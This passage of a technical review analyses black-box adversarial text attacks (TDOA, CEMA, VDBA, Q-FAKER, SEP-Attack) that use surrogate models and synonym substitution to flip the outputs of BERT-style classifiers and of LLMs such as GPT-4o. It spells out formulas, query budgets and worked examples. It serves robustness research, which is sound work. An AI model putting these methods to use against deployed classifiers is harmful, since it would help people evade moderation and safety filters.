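|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT, reviews | 46.1 | 73.6 | 50.4 | 38.4 | 64.0 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa, reviews | 41.5 | 75.7 | 43.8 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT, emotions | 41.9 | 62.3 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa, emotions | 41.0 | 64.0 | 24.7 | 46.5 | 52.0 |
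| Tweets | DistilBERT, reviews | 47.1 | 80.8 | 29.2 | 43.4 | 66.4 |
| Tweets | RoBERTa, reviews | 45.0 | 60.4 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT, emotions | 40.6 | 65.4 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 36.0 |
| Tweets | RoBERTa, emotions | 37.7 | 59.6 | 47.2 | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| Average | | 42.6 | 67.7 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 54.2 |

The paper's main table and its appendix differ on which victims two of the tweet results belong to, and the table here follows the appendix. If the appendix is right, CEMA's highest rate, 80.8%, came from attacking a film-review classifier on tweets. That classifier has little basis for judging tweets, so its answers may be easy to change.

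CEMA beats the best rival by 15 to 34 points, but three of the rivals are methods that CEMA also runs on its surrogates. On the DistilBERT film-review classifier, FD, TextBugger and HotFlip succeeded on 25%, 30% and 42% of reviews when they attacked the victim directly, with access to its gradients. CEMA reached 74% without that access. A surrogate trained on 80 texts can't match the victim's behavior better than the victim itself, so the difference must come from the conditions of the attacks. The direct attacks had at most 55 queries per text, while CEMA can search its surrogates without limit. A direct attack also stops as soon as the victim's label changes, which keeps its edits small. The three direct attacks produced texts with average similarities to the originals of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.93 for CEMA.

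With a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9 and six attack methods instead of three, CEMA's ASR on the two DistilBERT classifiers fell by only 3 to 6 points. The extra methods thus make up for some of the candidates that the stricter threshold removes.

CEMA's attack success rate against large language models was only 32% to 39%, about half its average against the small classifiers. DistilBERT and RoBERTa are closely related to BERT, which the surrogates resemble, so they probably share more weaknesses with the surrogates than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 do. Large language models may also be less affected by the misspellings that all three methods introduce.

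### Whether attack methods succeed independently

CEMA's strength depends more on its set of candidates than on any other part tested. Adding HotFlip and FD to TextBugger raised the average attack success rate from 37% to 68%. With TextBugger alone, CEMA was weaker than the best rival on five of the eight combinations of text and victim.

Wang and colleagues support this design with a theorem that adding a candidate never lowers the probability that at least one works, since a new candidate doesn't affect whether the others work. But CEMA sends only one candidate, so the theorem describes the success rate it would have if it always picked a working candidate when one exists.

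Part of CEMA's gain probably comes from HotFlip or FD producing better candidates than TextBugger, rather than from the vote. If the three methods each succeeded on 37% of texts, independently of one another, at least one would succeed on about 75%. To reach CEMA's 68%, the vote would have to pick a working candidate for about nine in ten of those texts, which would be remarkable for surrogates with so little training. Sending one of the three candidates at random would show how much the vote adds, but the paper doesn't include this control.

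The ceiling also depends on whether the methods succeed on the same texts. Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs formed from five methods. If two methods are independent, the share of texts on which both succeed should equal the product of their success rates. On average, the product was 39.07% and the observed share was 38.90%. They conclude that success with one method doesn't influence success with another.

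The average hides differences in opposite directions:

| Pair | Both succeed, predicted | Both succeed, observed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger and HotFlip | 52.6% | 57.5% | +4.9 |
| FD and HotFlip | 29.4% | 31.5% | +2.1 |
| FD and TextBugger | 29.4% | 31.0% | +1.6 |
| FD and SememePSO | 31.0% | 30.5% | −0.5 |
| DeepWordBug and TextBugger | 38.1% | 35.5% | −2.6 |
| DeepWordBug and SememePSO | 40.2% | 35.0% | −5.2 |

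The average absolute difference over all ten pairs is 2.4 points. Every success rate in the test is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of 200 texts. With that many texts, chance alone would typically cause differences of about 1.5 points, so the two largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

In practice, the outcomes of TextBugger and HotFlip are strongly dependent. TextBugger succeeded on 79% of the texts on which HotFlip succeeded, but on only 55% of the others. Both failed on 12.5% of texts, compared with the 7.6% expected if their failures were independent. This contradicts the step in the paper's proof that dependent methods fail together at most as often as independent ones, although the theorem holds without that step.

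CEMA's three methods all tend to succeed on the same texts. DeepWordBug, which alters characters, and SememePSO, which replaces words, complement each other better. At least one of them succeeded on 94% of texts, compared with 87.5% for TextBugger and HotFlip. An attacker who can send several candidates would benefit from choosing methods that fail on different texts. If the attacker can send only one, the benefit depends on the vote that selects it.

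### How much the victim's outputs add

CEMA improves steadily with more auxiliary texts, each of which costs one query. The table shows the average and range over the same eight combinations:

| Auxiliary texts | Average ASR | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.1% | 32.1% and 59.3% |
| 50 | 60.2% | 45.6% and 71.7% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 59.6% and 80.8% |
| 1,000 | 76.9% | 66.4% and 88.3% |
| 2,000 | 80.7% | 67.5% and 91.7% |

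The first 90 extra queries add 25 points, and the next 1,900 add only 13. At the largest query budget, the attacker queries the victim on nearly every text before altering it, which loses most of the savings in queries.

Most surprisingly, CEMA matches the best rivals with only ten texts, when each retrained surrogate learns from just eight, or about four per class. It also does better with ten texts than it does with 100 texts and a single attack method. Surrogates trained on so few texts can have learned hardly anything specific to the victim, which fits the idea that learning almost any division of the texts is enough to find the important words.

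The table can't separate the value of the victim's outputs from the value of the texts, because both increase together. Giving CEMA the same 100 texts with and without the victim's outputs could separate them. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they attacked a system with six tasks, four of them classification, which adds outputs to the vectors that CEMA clusters. The average ASR was 71.3%, slightly higher than the 67.7% with fewer tasks, so additional outputs may help a little.

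The source of the texts matters more. When the auxiliary texts came from the other dataset, the average ASR fell from 68% to 54%. The smallest and largest drops were both on the DistilBERT emotion classifier, at 1.5 points for film reviews and 29 points for tweets. An attacker who can't collect texts like the ones they want to alter will therefore probably have a weaker attack, though often still a useful one.

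### Surrogates without any victim outputs

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) studied an attacker who can't query a neural network and has neither its parameters nor its training data. Earlier work had defined this setting and named it "no-box", but hadn't provided a practical attack.

VDBA, from May 2025, applies the clustering approach in this setting. It trains a tree of surrogates instead of a single one, so that an error near one surrogate's boundary is less likely to ruin the attack. Like CEMA, it runs several attack methods, and it picks a candidate with a score based on similarity and the effect on the surrogates. It changed the answers of language models, including Qwen2 and GPT models, on 28% to 46% of texts.

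That range overlaps with CEMA's 32% to 39%, although CEMA had seen 100 outputs from each victim. The results for small models conflict. VDBA reached 45% on a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews, below CEMA's 76%, but 86% on one trained on GoEmotions, above CEMA's 64%. The papers may have used different versions of these models and different limits on editing, so the comparison is rough. Still, if the victim's outputs were essential, CEMA should have scored higher on both classifiers.

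In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) train the surrogate on a public dataset for the victim's task, so none of the labels come from the victim. To attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, for instance, they train the surrogate on another. The surrogate is GPT-2 with an added layer of about 1,000 parameters, and they train only this layer. They use about 200,000 training texts, far more than the clustering attacks need.

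Q-FAKER also changes texts differently. It keeps the first half of the original and lets GPT-2 write the rest. Before each new word, it shifts the model's internal state $h_t$ in the direction that increases the surrogate's error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

It repeats this small step ten times, with $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\gamma = 1$. It then blends the new word probabilities with GPT-2's original ones to keep the text fluent, and draws the next word from the blend. The victim receives only the finished text.

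Na and colleagues report attack success rates of 54.6% and 43.3% against BERT classifiers on two datasets of sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% on two spam datasets. The rates on spam may be low because the unchanged first half of an email is enough to identify it as spam. The other attacks in the test mostly scored close to zero, but they had only ten queries per text, which is too few for word-by-word searches such as TextFooler.

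Rewriting half of a text can change its meaning. For example, if a review reads "The room was small, but we would gladly stay again", a generator that sees only the first half may add "and the shower was cold", and a classifier would then be correct to answer "negative". Na and colleagues found that keeping less of the original raised the attack success rate but sharply lowered similarity. The strength of the steering made little difference, which suggests that much of the effect comes simply from replacing text.

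The human evaluation is more favourable. Four people judged 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. In the sensitive-information dataset, they correctly labelled 84% of the original texts and 82% of the altered ones. In the spam dataset, they correctly labelled 97% of the originals and 94% of the altered texts. They rated the preservation of meaning at about 3.8 out of 5. The original labels therefore usually still fit the altered texts, although these were not close paraphrases. With so few texts, a difference of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

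### SEP-Attack: strong surrogates and ten tries

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use conventional surrogates and get much better results than the TDOA test would suggest. To attack BERT, they combine four other classifiers trained for the same task: ALBERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of network. The attack measures how strongly the group still supports the correct label $y$ for a text $X$:

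$$\delta(X, y) = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n\left(M_n(X, y) - \max_{y' \neq y} M_n(X, y')\right)$$

$M_n(X, y)$ is the probability that surrogate $n$ gives to $y$, and $w_n$ is the surrogate's weight. For example, two surrogates might each have a weight of 0.5. If one gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and another label 0.2, while the other surrogate gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then $\delta$ is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the weighted average probability is still higher for the correct label.

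Since the attacker can't know which surrogate most resembles the victim, SEP-Attack draws many random sets of weights and keeps four that differ strongly. For each set, it ranks the words and replaces them with the synonyms that lower $\delta$ most. It makes changes up to a distance of 0.2 from the original, then undoes the least useful ones until the distance is below 0.15. If distance means the share of changed words, a 40-word text would get up to eight changes, then be cut back to about six. Ten rounds with each of the four sets produce 40 candidates.

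SEP-Attack then sends the victim up to ten candidates. It prioritizes those whose close neighbours, made by swapping in another synonym, also have a low $\delta$. The assumption is that a candidate that works on the surrogates with only one exact wording is unlikely to work on the victim.

| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 tries | Best attack with 100 queries | Best other surrogate attack, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
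| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 63.1% | 38.0% |
| News | 58.8% | 40.5% | 22.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 45.9% | 42.7% |
| Long film reviews | 99.1% | 45.4% | 37.4% |

These results are for BERT. Liu and colleagues also report success rates of 32% to 42% on news and 64% to 73% on Yelp reviews against three language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. On 100 Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 64% of the time against Alibaba's commercial service and 75% of the time against Google's. The attack can change many words in a long text, since 15% of a 215-word film review is about 32 words. LBA, the search method that sends its queries to the victim, changed only about 4% of the words in such reviews.

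Selecting candidates adds almost nothing here. Without it, the ASR fell from 58.8% to 58.4% on news and from 93.0% to 92.7% on Yelp reviews. (The paper's comparison lists 99.1% for the full attack on Yelp, which is probably a copying error, since that is its result for long film reviews.) One reason may be that the test uses only one neighbour for a text of up to 50 words, which gives little information about the text's surroundings. Selection also matters less when the attacker can send ten of 40 candidates than when they can send only one.

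Changing the text too much at first and then restoring words matters more. When the first stage stopped at a distance of 0.175 instead of 0.2, with the same final limit, the attack success rate on news fell from 58.8% to 50.2%. The search method also explains why SEP-Attack does so much better than the older ensemble attack, which applies TextFooler to a group of surrogates and reached only 12.7% on news in the same tests.

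SEP-Attack's results make it unlikely that conventional surrogates are weak in general. They did badly in TDOA's test, which used one surrogate and one try, but did well in SEP-Attack's, which used four task-trained models, a better search and ten tries. Clustering is still valuable when the attacker has no labelled data for the victim's task, or can't tell what the task is because the label list is hidden, since Q-FAKER and SEP-Attack would then have nothing to train on.

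The success rates on language models come from different tasks and models, so they don't amount to a ranking:

| Attack | Surrogates' training data | Victim outputs | Tries per text | ASR on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA | 50 clustered texts | 50 | 1 | 32–51% |
| CEMA | 100 clustered texts | 100 | 1 | 32–39% |
| VDBA | clustered texts | 0 | 1 | 28–46% |
| SEP-Attack | labelled texts for the same task | 0 | 10 | 32–73% |

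The three clustering attacks come from one research group, and Wenqiang Wang is first author on all three papers. They share datasets, victims and many baselines, so an unusual choice, such as the 55-query limit or the use of film-review classifiers on tweets, could favour all three. SEP-Attack comes from other researchers, but its eight baselines include none of the clustering attacks. A test by a second group would be most informative if it gave CEMA and SEP-Attack the same victims, one try per text and the same similarity limit.

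## Steering a text towards the farthest class

The simplest way to use a surrogate model is to change words in a text until the surrogate's label changes, then send the result to the victim. TDOA gives this search a target, the coarse class whose texts are least similar to the text under attack, and chooses each change to push the text towards that class. Wang and colleagues added the target because many texts that barely fool a surrogate don't fool the victim.

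### Why the nearest boundary transfers badly

A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that get different labels. A surrogate trained on 50 texts won't have exactly the same boundary as the victim. If the attack stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes, the text is only just past the surrogate's boundary, and the victim may still give it the original label.

Wang and colleagues point out that this is worst for texts that start close to the surrogate's boundary, because one small edit can end the attack. An invented model with a single dimension shows the effect. Suppose the surrogate's boundary is at zero and the victim's is at a random point around it, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The text starts at distance $s$ before the surrogate's boundary and ends at distance $d$ past it. If both models agree on the original text, the victim's label changes with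 probability

$$P = \frac{\Phi(d) - \Phi(-s)}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Start | Ends 0.1 past the boundary | Ends 1 past the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 before the boundary | 53% | 84% |
| 0.2 before the boundary | 21% | 73% |

Going further helps both texts, but it helps the borderline text more.

Liu and colleagues designed SEP-Attack to favour candidates whose close neighbours also fool the surrogates. An attack that stops at the first label change doesn't check those neighbours, so its text may fool the surrogate only in one exact wording.

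### Choosing the class

TDOA represents each coarse class by the average embedding of its auxiliary texts. If $S_j$ is the set of $n_j$ auxiliary texts in class $C_j$, the average is

$$E(C_j) = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in S_j} E(x)$$

The distance from a text $x_i$ to each class is one minus the cosine similarity, and the farthest class is the one with the largest distance:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{E(x_i)\cdot E(C_j)}{\lVert E(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert E(C_j)\rVert}, \qquad y_i^{\text{far}} = \arg\max_j d_{ij}$$

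This step needs no extra queries or training, and it uses only the vectors of the texts.

The toy case with six texts gave three clusters, which a person would call positive, neutral and negative. Suppose the attacker now wants to alter "The hotel was quiet and the staff were friendly", with the invented text vector (0.7, 0.4):

| Class | Average text vector | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
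| Positive | (0.85, 0.70) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Neutral | (0.50, 0.15) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Negative | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The farthest class is the negative one, as a person would expect, but in an embedding it isn't always the opposite emotion. In the same toy case, the complaint "Someone scratched my new car" has a similarity of 0.82 to the positive class and only 0.54 to the neutral one. TDOA would therefore steer it towards the neutral class, making it more like a notice about opening hours. That might remove the label "Angry", but it wouldn't steer the text towards "Joy".

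Wang and colleagues also hope that a distant target will help with texts whose labels come from two broad groups, such as Disappointment and Surprise. The benefit is doubtful in this example, because the class farthest from a disappointed text may well be the positive one, which is also the class closer to surprise. The attack could remove Disappointment but make Surprise more likely to stay.

The formula also has a small gap because it searches all classes, including the one the surrogate currently assigns to the text. That class will usually be close, but the surrogate's label can differ from the class with the nearest average. If the current class were the farthest, each edit would strengthen the label the attacker wants to change. Excluding the current class from the search would prevent this.

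### Choosing and replacing the words

To find the words that matter, TDOA deletes each one in turn and checks how much the surrogate's probability for the farthest class rises. For a text $S$ and the same text without word $w$, the priority score is

$$PS_w = P_{f_s}(y^{\text{far}} \mid S_{\setminus w}) - P_{f_s}(y^{\text{far}} \mid S)$$

TextFooler also deletes words, but it mainly measures the fall in the original label's score. The two rules can rank words differently. With invented probabilities for the hotel review, the surrogate might give:

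| Word deleted | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Priority in TDOA | Fall in positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | – | – |
| hotel | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| quiet | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| staff | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| friendly | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

An attack designed only to move the review out of the positive class would start with "quiet", but deleting that word mostly makes the review neutral. TDOA starts with "friendly", followed by "staff", "quiet" and "hotel".

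For each word in this order, a synonym tool supplies several replacements. TDOA tries them all on the surrogate and keeps the one that gives the farthest class the highest probability:

$$\tilde{w}^* = \arg\max_{\tilde{w}} P_{f_s}\left(y^{\text{far}} \mid S_{[w \to \tilde{w}]}\right)$$

If "cordial", "amiable" and "familiar" raise the negative probability to 0.07, 0.08 and 0.18, TDOA chooses "familiar". The attack on the hotel review could then continue like this:

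| Text | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel was quiet and the staff were friendly | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| The hotel was quiet and the staff were familiar | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| The hotel was quiet and the personnel were familiar | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| The hotel was hushed and the personnel were familiar | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

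After the third replacement, the surrogate labels the text neutral and the attack stops. The attacker sends this version to the victim. The example also shows that choosing synonyms by their effect on a classifier can change the meaning of the text, since "familiar" staff aren't necessarily friendly.

Deletion is a rough way to rank words. Liu and colleagues object that removing a word changes its context, which distorts the estimate of its importance. For example, deleting "not" from "The staff were not rude" reverses the meaning, so "not" would rank first even though it has no useful synonym. TDOA also computes the ranking only once, so it can become outdated as other words change.

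TDOA also never revisits a word that it has replaced. Guo and colleagues criticise this restriction in attacks that query the victim, where trying more combinations would take more queries. The restriction is less justified in TDOA because the search runs on the attacker's own computer. If five words have ten synonyms each, and each word can also be left unchanged, there are $11^5 = 161{,}051$ possible versions of the text. An attacker could test a good share of these on a small surrogate without querying the victim.

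### When the attack stops

TDOA replaces words until the surrogate's label changes or the similarity to the original falls to a threshold $\tau$. If $x^t$ is the text after $t$ replacements, the final version is $x^{t^*}$, with

$$t^* = \min\left\{t : f_s(x^t) \neq f_s(x) \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{sim}(x^t, x) \leq \tau\right\}$$

Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.94. The attack succeeds if the text gets any new label, so the hotel review does not have to reach the negative class, which is used only as a target to set the direction of the edits.

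The direction can still matter. Without a target, the attack might replace "quiet" with "silent", which could give probabilities of 0.44 for positive, 0.48 for neutral and 0.08 for negative. The surrogate would then label the text neutral after one change, but the text would contain almost no sign of a negative review. The targeted version is also labelled neutral, but its negative probability is 0.29. It has moved further from the positive class, so a victim model with a slightly different boundary is more likely to change its label.

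However, stopping at the first new label can still leave the text just past the surrogate's boundary. A safety margin would address this. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of attacks on models that choose from a closed list of answers, keeps searching until the answer is wrong by a margin of 0.1, so that a borderline error doesn't end the search. TDOA could use the same rule on its surrogate without extra queries, although it would have to change more words.

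In the formula, the attack stops once the similarity has fallen to 0.94 or less, so the final text it sends can be below that threshold. This text may also still have its original label on the surrogate.

The published averages limit how many texts the similarity rule can have stopped. For tweets sent to GPT-4o, the average similarity was 0.973. No text can score above 1, and texts stopped by the rule scored at most 0.94, so these texts can make up at most $(1 - 0.973)/0.06 = 45\%$ of the total, assuming the reported average uses the same measure as the rule. At least 55% therefore either changed class on the surrogate or ran out of words to replace. With four clusters, the average similarity was 0.947, and the same calculation gives a limit of 88%.

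### What the target adds

Wang and colleagues tested the target by removing it and leaving the rest of TDOA unchanged:

| | With the target | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on language models | 45.5% | 37.1% |
| LI-ASR on multi-label models | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| Average similarity | 0.969 | 0.978 |

The paper's description of this test is confusing because it says LI-ASR rises from 40.71% to 33.81%. But the higher success rates and lower similarity both match the main results for the full method, so the target is clearly associated with more success and heavier editing.

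The drop in ASR may be smaller than it looks. The full method's 45.5% is the average for tweets alone, while the 40.7% for LI-ASR covers both tweets and film reviews. Over both, the full method's ASR is 43.5%. If the 37.1% also covers both, the target adds 6.4 points instead of 8.5.

Some of the gain probably comes from changing the texts more. But the target seems to raise LI-ASR with less change to the texts than a fourth cluster does. It added 6.9 points while similarity fell by 0.009, whereas going from three clusters to four added 5.9 points while similarity fell by 0.023.

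The test also bears on why TDOA does better with more clusters. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so any change that raises the farthest class lowers the original class by the same amount. A targeted and an untargeted attack then choose the same words and synonyms, as long as the farthest class isn't the text's current one. TDOA's result with two clusters can therefore stand in for an attack without a target:

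| Clusters | Target | LI-ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | makes no difference | 35.8% |
| 3 | off | 33.8% |
| 3 | on | 40.7% |

Adding a third cluster helped only when the attack targeted the farthest class. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation that more clusters help because the farthest class becomes more distant. The support is modest because switching the clustering method alone changed LI-ASR on tweets by 12 points.

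### Results on models that return several labels

The multi-label victims are public BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models trained on GoEmotions. These are old architectures, from 2018 for BERT and 2019 for the other two. The table shows LI-ASR for TDOA and for the best of its rivals, which Wang and colleagues divide by what they can see of the victim:

| Texts | Victim | TDOA, one try | TDOA, five tries | Best rival, labels only | Best rival, scores or gradients |
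|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | BERT | 42.3% | 67.3% | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | 52.9% | 76.3% | 24.9% | 39.0% |
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 41.6% | 66.2% | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 32.1% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 46.1% | 69.7% | 24.5% | 37.6% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 29.3% | 43.3% | 22.2% | 28.4% |

With one try, TDOA removed between 29% and 53% of the original labels. It beat the best label-only rival by 17 points on average. It also beat every attack with access to the victim's scores or gradients, though by only one point on film reviews with RoBERTa.

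Surprisingly, an attacker with less information does better, probably in part because the older attacks have a different goal. Wang and colleagues describe them as changing words until the label with the highest probability changes. If a text has three labels, such an attack can stop after replacing one, which scores a third of a point on LI-ASR. TDOA is designed to push the text out of a whole group of labels, which suits this measure better. The comparison would be fairer if the older attacks were given a goal such as removing every original label.

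### Results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025. In these tests, the prompt listed six emotions for tweets or five degrees of sentiment for film reviews. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), and the average number of queries per text for the two strongest competing attacks. CE Attack asks the model for its confidence, and Emoji Attack adds sequences of emojis.

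| Texts | Victim | TDOA, one try | TDOA, five tries | CE Attack | Emoji Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% (17 queries) | 49.9% (9 queries) |
| Tweets | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% (15 queries) | 46.0% (10 queries) |
| Film reviews | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% (12 queries) | 49.6% (10 queries) |
| Film reviews | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% (16 queries) | 45.3% (9 queries) |

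CE Attack had a higher success rate than the one-try version of TDOA in all four tests. Emoji Attack also beat it on GPT-4o, and HQA and LeapAttack beat it on film reviews with GPT-4o, with success rates of about 36% each. TDOA's advantage here is that it needs few queries per text.

TDOA with five tries had the highest success rate in every row, but on film reviews with GPT-4o it led CE Attack by only half a point. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of texts, but even with 1,000, each figure would have a margin of error of about three points either way. TDOA's altered texts were closer to the originals, though, with a similarity of about 0.97 against 0.93 to 0.94 for CE Attack, so its lead might have been clearer at equal similarity.

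The results for HQA and LeapAttack, two of the weaker rivals, look unreliable. On GPT-4.1, each has exactly the same success rate, similarity and query count for tweets as for film reviews. Different texts are unlikely to produce six identical figures, so one set is probably a copying error.

TDOA did better against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o, by about 10 points on tweets and 19 on film reviews. HQA and Emoji Attack did slightly worse against GPT-4.1 in most comparisons, so GPT-4.1 isn't easier to fool in general. It may just happen to resemble TDOA's surrogate more closely than GPT-4o does.

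The five-step sentiment scale also makes success easier. CE Attack reached a 55.6% success rate on GPT-4o with this scale, but at most 28.4% in tests by Formento and colleagues, which used only positive and negative labels. Other settings probably differed too.

### Results with fixed labels

Wang and colleagues also ran TDOA on two ordinary classifiers that give each film review one sentiment label from a closed set of five.

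| Attack | Access to the victim | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, one try | labels | 50.6% | 42.5% |
| TDOA, five tries | labels | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| CE Attack | labels | 42.8% (46 queries) | 31.6% (58 queries) |
| LeapAttack | labels | 41.4% (54 queries) | 33.6% (54 queries) |
| TextBugger | scores and gradients | 79.1% (40 queries) | 69.1% (49 queries) |

With one try, TDOA did better than every other label-only attack but much worse than TextBugger. Its surrogate and target therefore also help with fixed labels, and its success on open label sets may owe as much to this general strength as to its handling of varied outputs.

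CEMA's success rates of 74% and 76% on film reviews are much higher, but the 23-point gap between CEMA and TDOA is hard to interpret because results for another attack, TextBugger, differ by almost 50 points between the two sets of experiments. Against DistilBERT, TextBugger succeeded on 79.1% of reviews in the TDOA experiments and on only 30% in the CEMA experiments. The query limit in the CEMA experiments may explain part of this difference.

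### Five tries are worth about two

TDOA's five versions of a text often fail together, so they succeed less often than five independent tries would. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of five succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^5$. Solving $1 - (1-p)^k = \text{observed rate}$ for $k$ gives the number of independent tries that would have done as well as the five versions:

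| Texts | Victim | One try | Five, if independent | Five, observed | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 93% | 63.7% | 1.9 |
| Tweets | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 97% | 75.2% | 2.0 |
| Film reviews | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 85% | 56.1% | 2.1 |
| Film reviews | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 97% | 80.7% | 2.3 |

In all four tests, five versions achieved about as much as two independent attempts would have.

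There are several possible reasons. The five versions come from the same surrogate, so if its estimate of which words matter is wrong, all five may change the wrong ones. Some texts, such as "I am so angry", are also hard to attack with any synonym because there are few ways to hide the emotion without changing the meaning. The lower-ranked versions may also be weaker. If the tries on GPT-4o with tweets were independent, the other four versions would each need a success rate of only about 12% to produce the observed total.

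Correlated failures reduce what an attacker gains from further tries. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 36% of the tweets resist every version, while each try on the others succeeds independently with probability 0.64. These assumptions reproduce both GPT-4o figures. The first try then has a 41% chance of success. If it fails, the tweet is more likely to be a resistant one, so the second try has only a 25% chance, and after two failures the third has 12%. Ten tries would succeed on about 64% of tweets, almost the same as five tries.

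If this is roughly right, an attacker would do better to use further queries on a different text than on another version of one whose earlier versions failed. Reporting the success rate of each of the five versions, and how often they fail on the same texts, would show which explanation is right.

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of inputs on which at least one candidate succeeds and the share of all candidates that succeed. With five candidates for each of ten inputs, both rates are 40% if all five succeed on four inputs and none succeed on the other six. If the same 20 successes are spread over all ten inputs, the first rate is 100% and the second is still 40%.

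### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no published test of TDOA on a model released in 2026. In their 2026 papers, Guo et al. and Liu et al. also attacked older models, such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5.

General language benchmarks give weak evidence of progress. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety and robustness tests, GPT-4o scored 92.9 on texts with altered words, GPT-5 94.5 and Gemini 3 97.0. These alterations do not come from a search for the model's weak points, and a higher score may only mean the model is better at the task in general.

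The closest evidence comes from decision models, which choose from a closed list and return a probability for each answer. TypeSafe AI announced the best-known one, Jev, in September 2026. Hu and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in questions that Jev had answered correctly, using its probabilities to guide the search. They then used language models to check whether the original answer was still correct for each altered question.

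The synonym attack succeeded on 27.5% of questions before the review and 9.1% after it. Searches still counted as successful after the review took a median of 109 queries. Repeating unaltered questions gave a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so random variation explains little of the attack's success. The same altered texts caused errors on 3.2% to 10.4% of questions when sent to eight open decision models without further search.

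Edits made in one try, without a search, did far worse. Hu and colleagues took a sample of Jev's questions and had a language model propose a single change to the characters, words or sentence structure of each. These changes succeeded 0.8% of the time. TDOA should do better because it searches on a surrogate first.

Lan and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They used Jev as the surrogate for two word-replacement attacks, TextFooler and SememePSO, and sent the altered texts unchanged to five other decision models. The table includes only texts for which two separate language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still gave the correct answer:

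| Attack | Jev | KEV | AutoTrust | OpenJEV | Bosun | Liquid D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 13.2% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| SememePSO | 37.4% | 17.1% | 9.9% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 18.5% |

Transfer rates of 5% to 19% are well below TDOA's 32% to 51%, even though Jev is a much more capable surrogate than a small network trained on 50 texts. Differences in the tasks explain part of the gap, because many of the questions concern facts, spam or the right tool for a job, where the possible answers are further apart than "joy" and "love".

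Success rates also fall when the two language models must agree that the original label still fits the changed text. On film-review sentences, TextFooler changed 30.6% of Jev's correct answers without this check and 12.2% with it. SememePSO's rate fell from 64.3% to 13.3%. The check also rejects texts that fool the checking models, so some of the rejected successes may have been real.

No one has checked TDOA's results in this way. In the synonym tests on Jev, between a fifth and two fifths of the successes survived the check. If the same were true of TDOA on GPT-4o with tweets, its 40.8% success rate would fall to between 8% and 16%. This range is rough, because TDOA replaces fewer words in some texts and its emotion labels are harder to check. But it is close to the transfer rates on the 2026 decision models, which suggests that much of the apparent gap between the older and newer victims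 could come from how researchers count success.

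## Applying classification attacks to translation and other generated text

TDOA and CEMA attack translators with the same kind of surrogate model they use against emotion taggers. A translator has no label list, so Wang and colleagues treat each correct translation of a sentence as a label and use clustering to reduce this infinite set to a few classes. Both attacks lower translation scores with very few queries. But a lower score doesn't always mean the translator made an error, because an altered sentence may need a different translation.

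### From infinitely many translations to a few classes

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), an attack on translation and summarisation models, was an early paper to describe the difficulty of treating every output sentence as a label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label out of an almost infinite number. An untargeted attack is too easy, because any change to the output, such as replacing "the" with "a", produces a new label.

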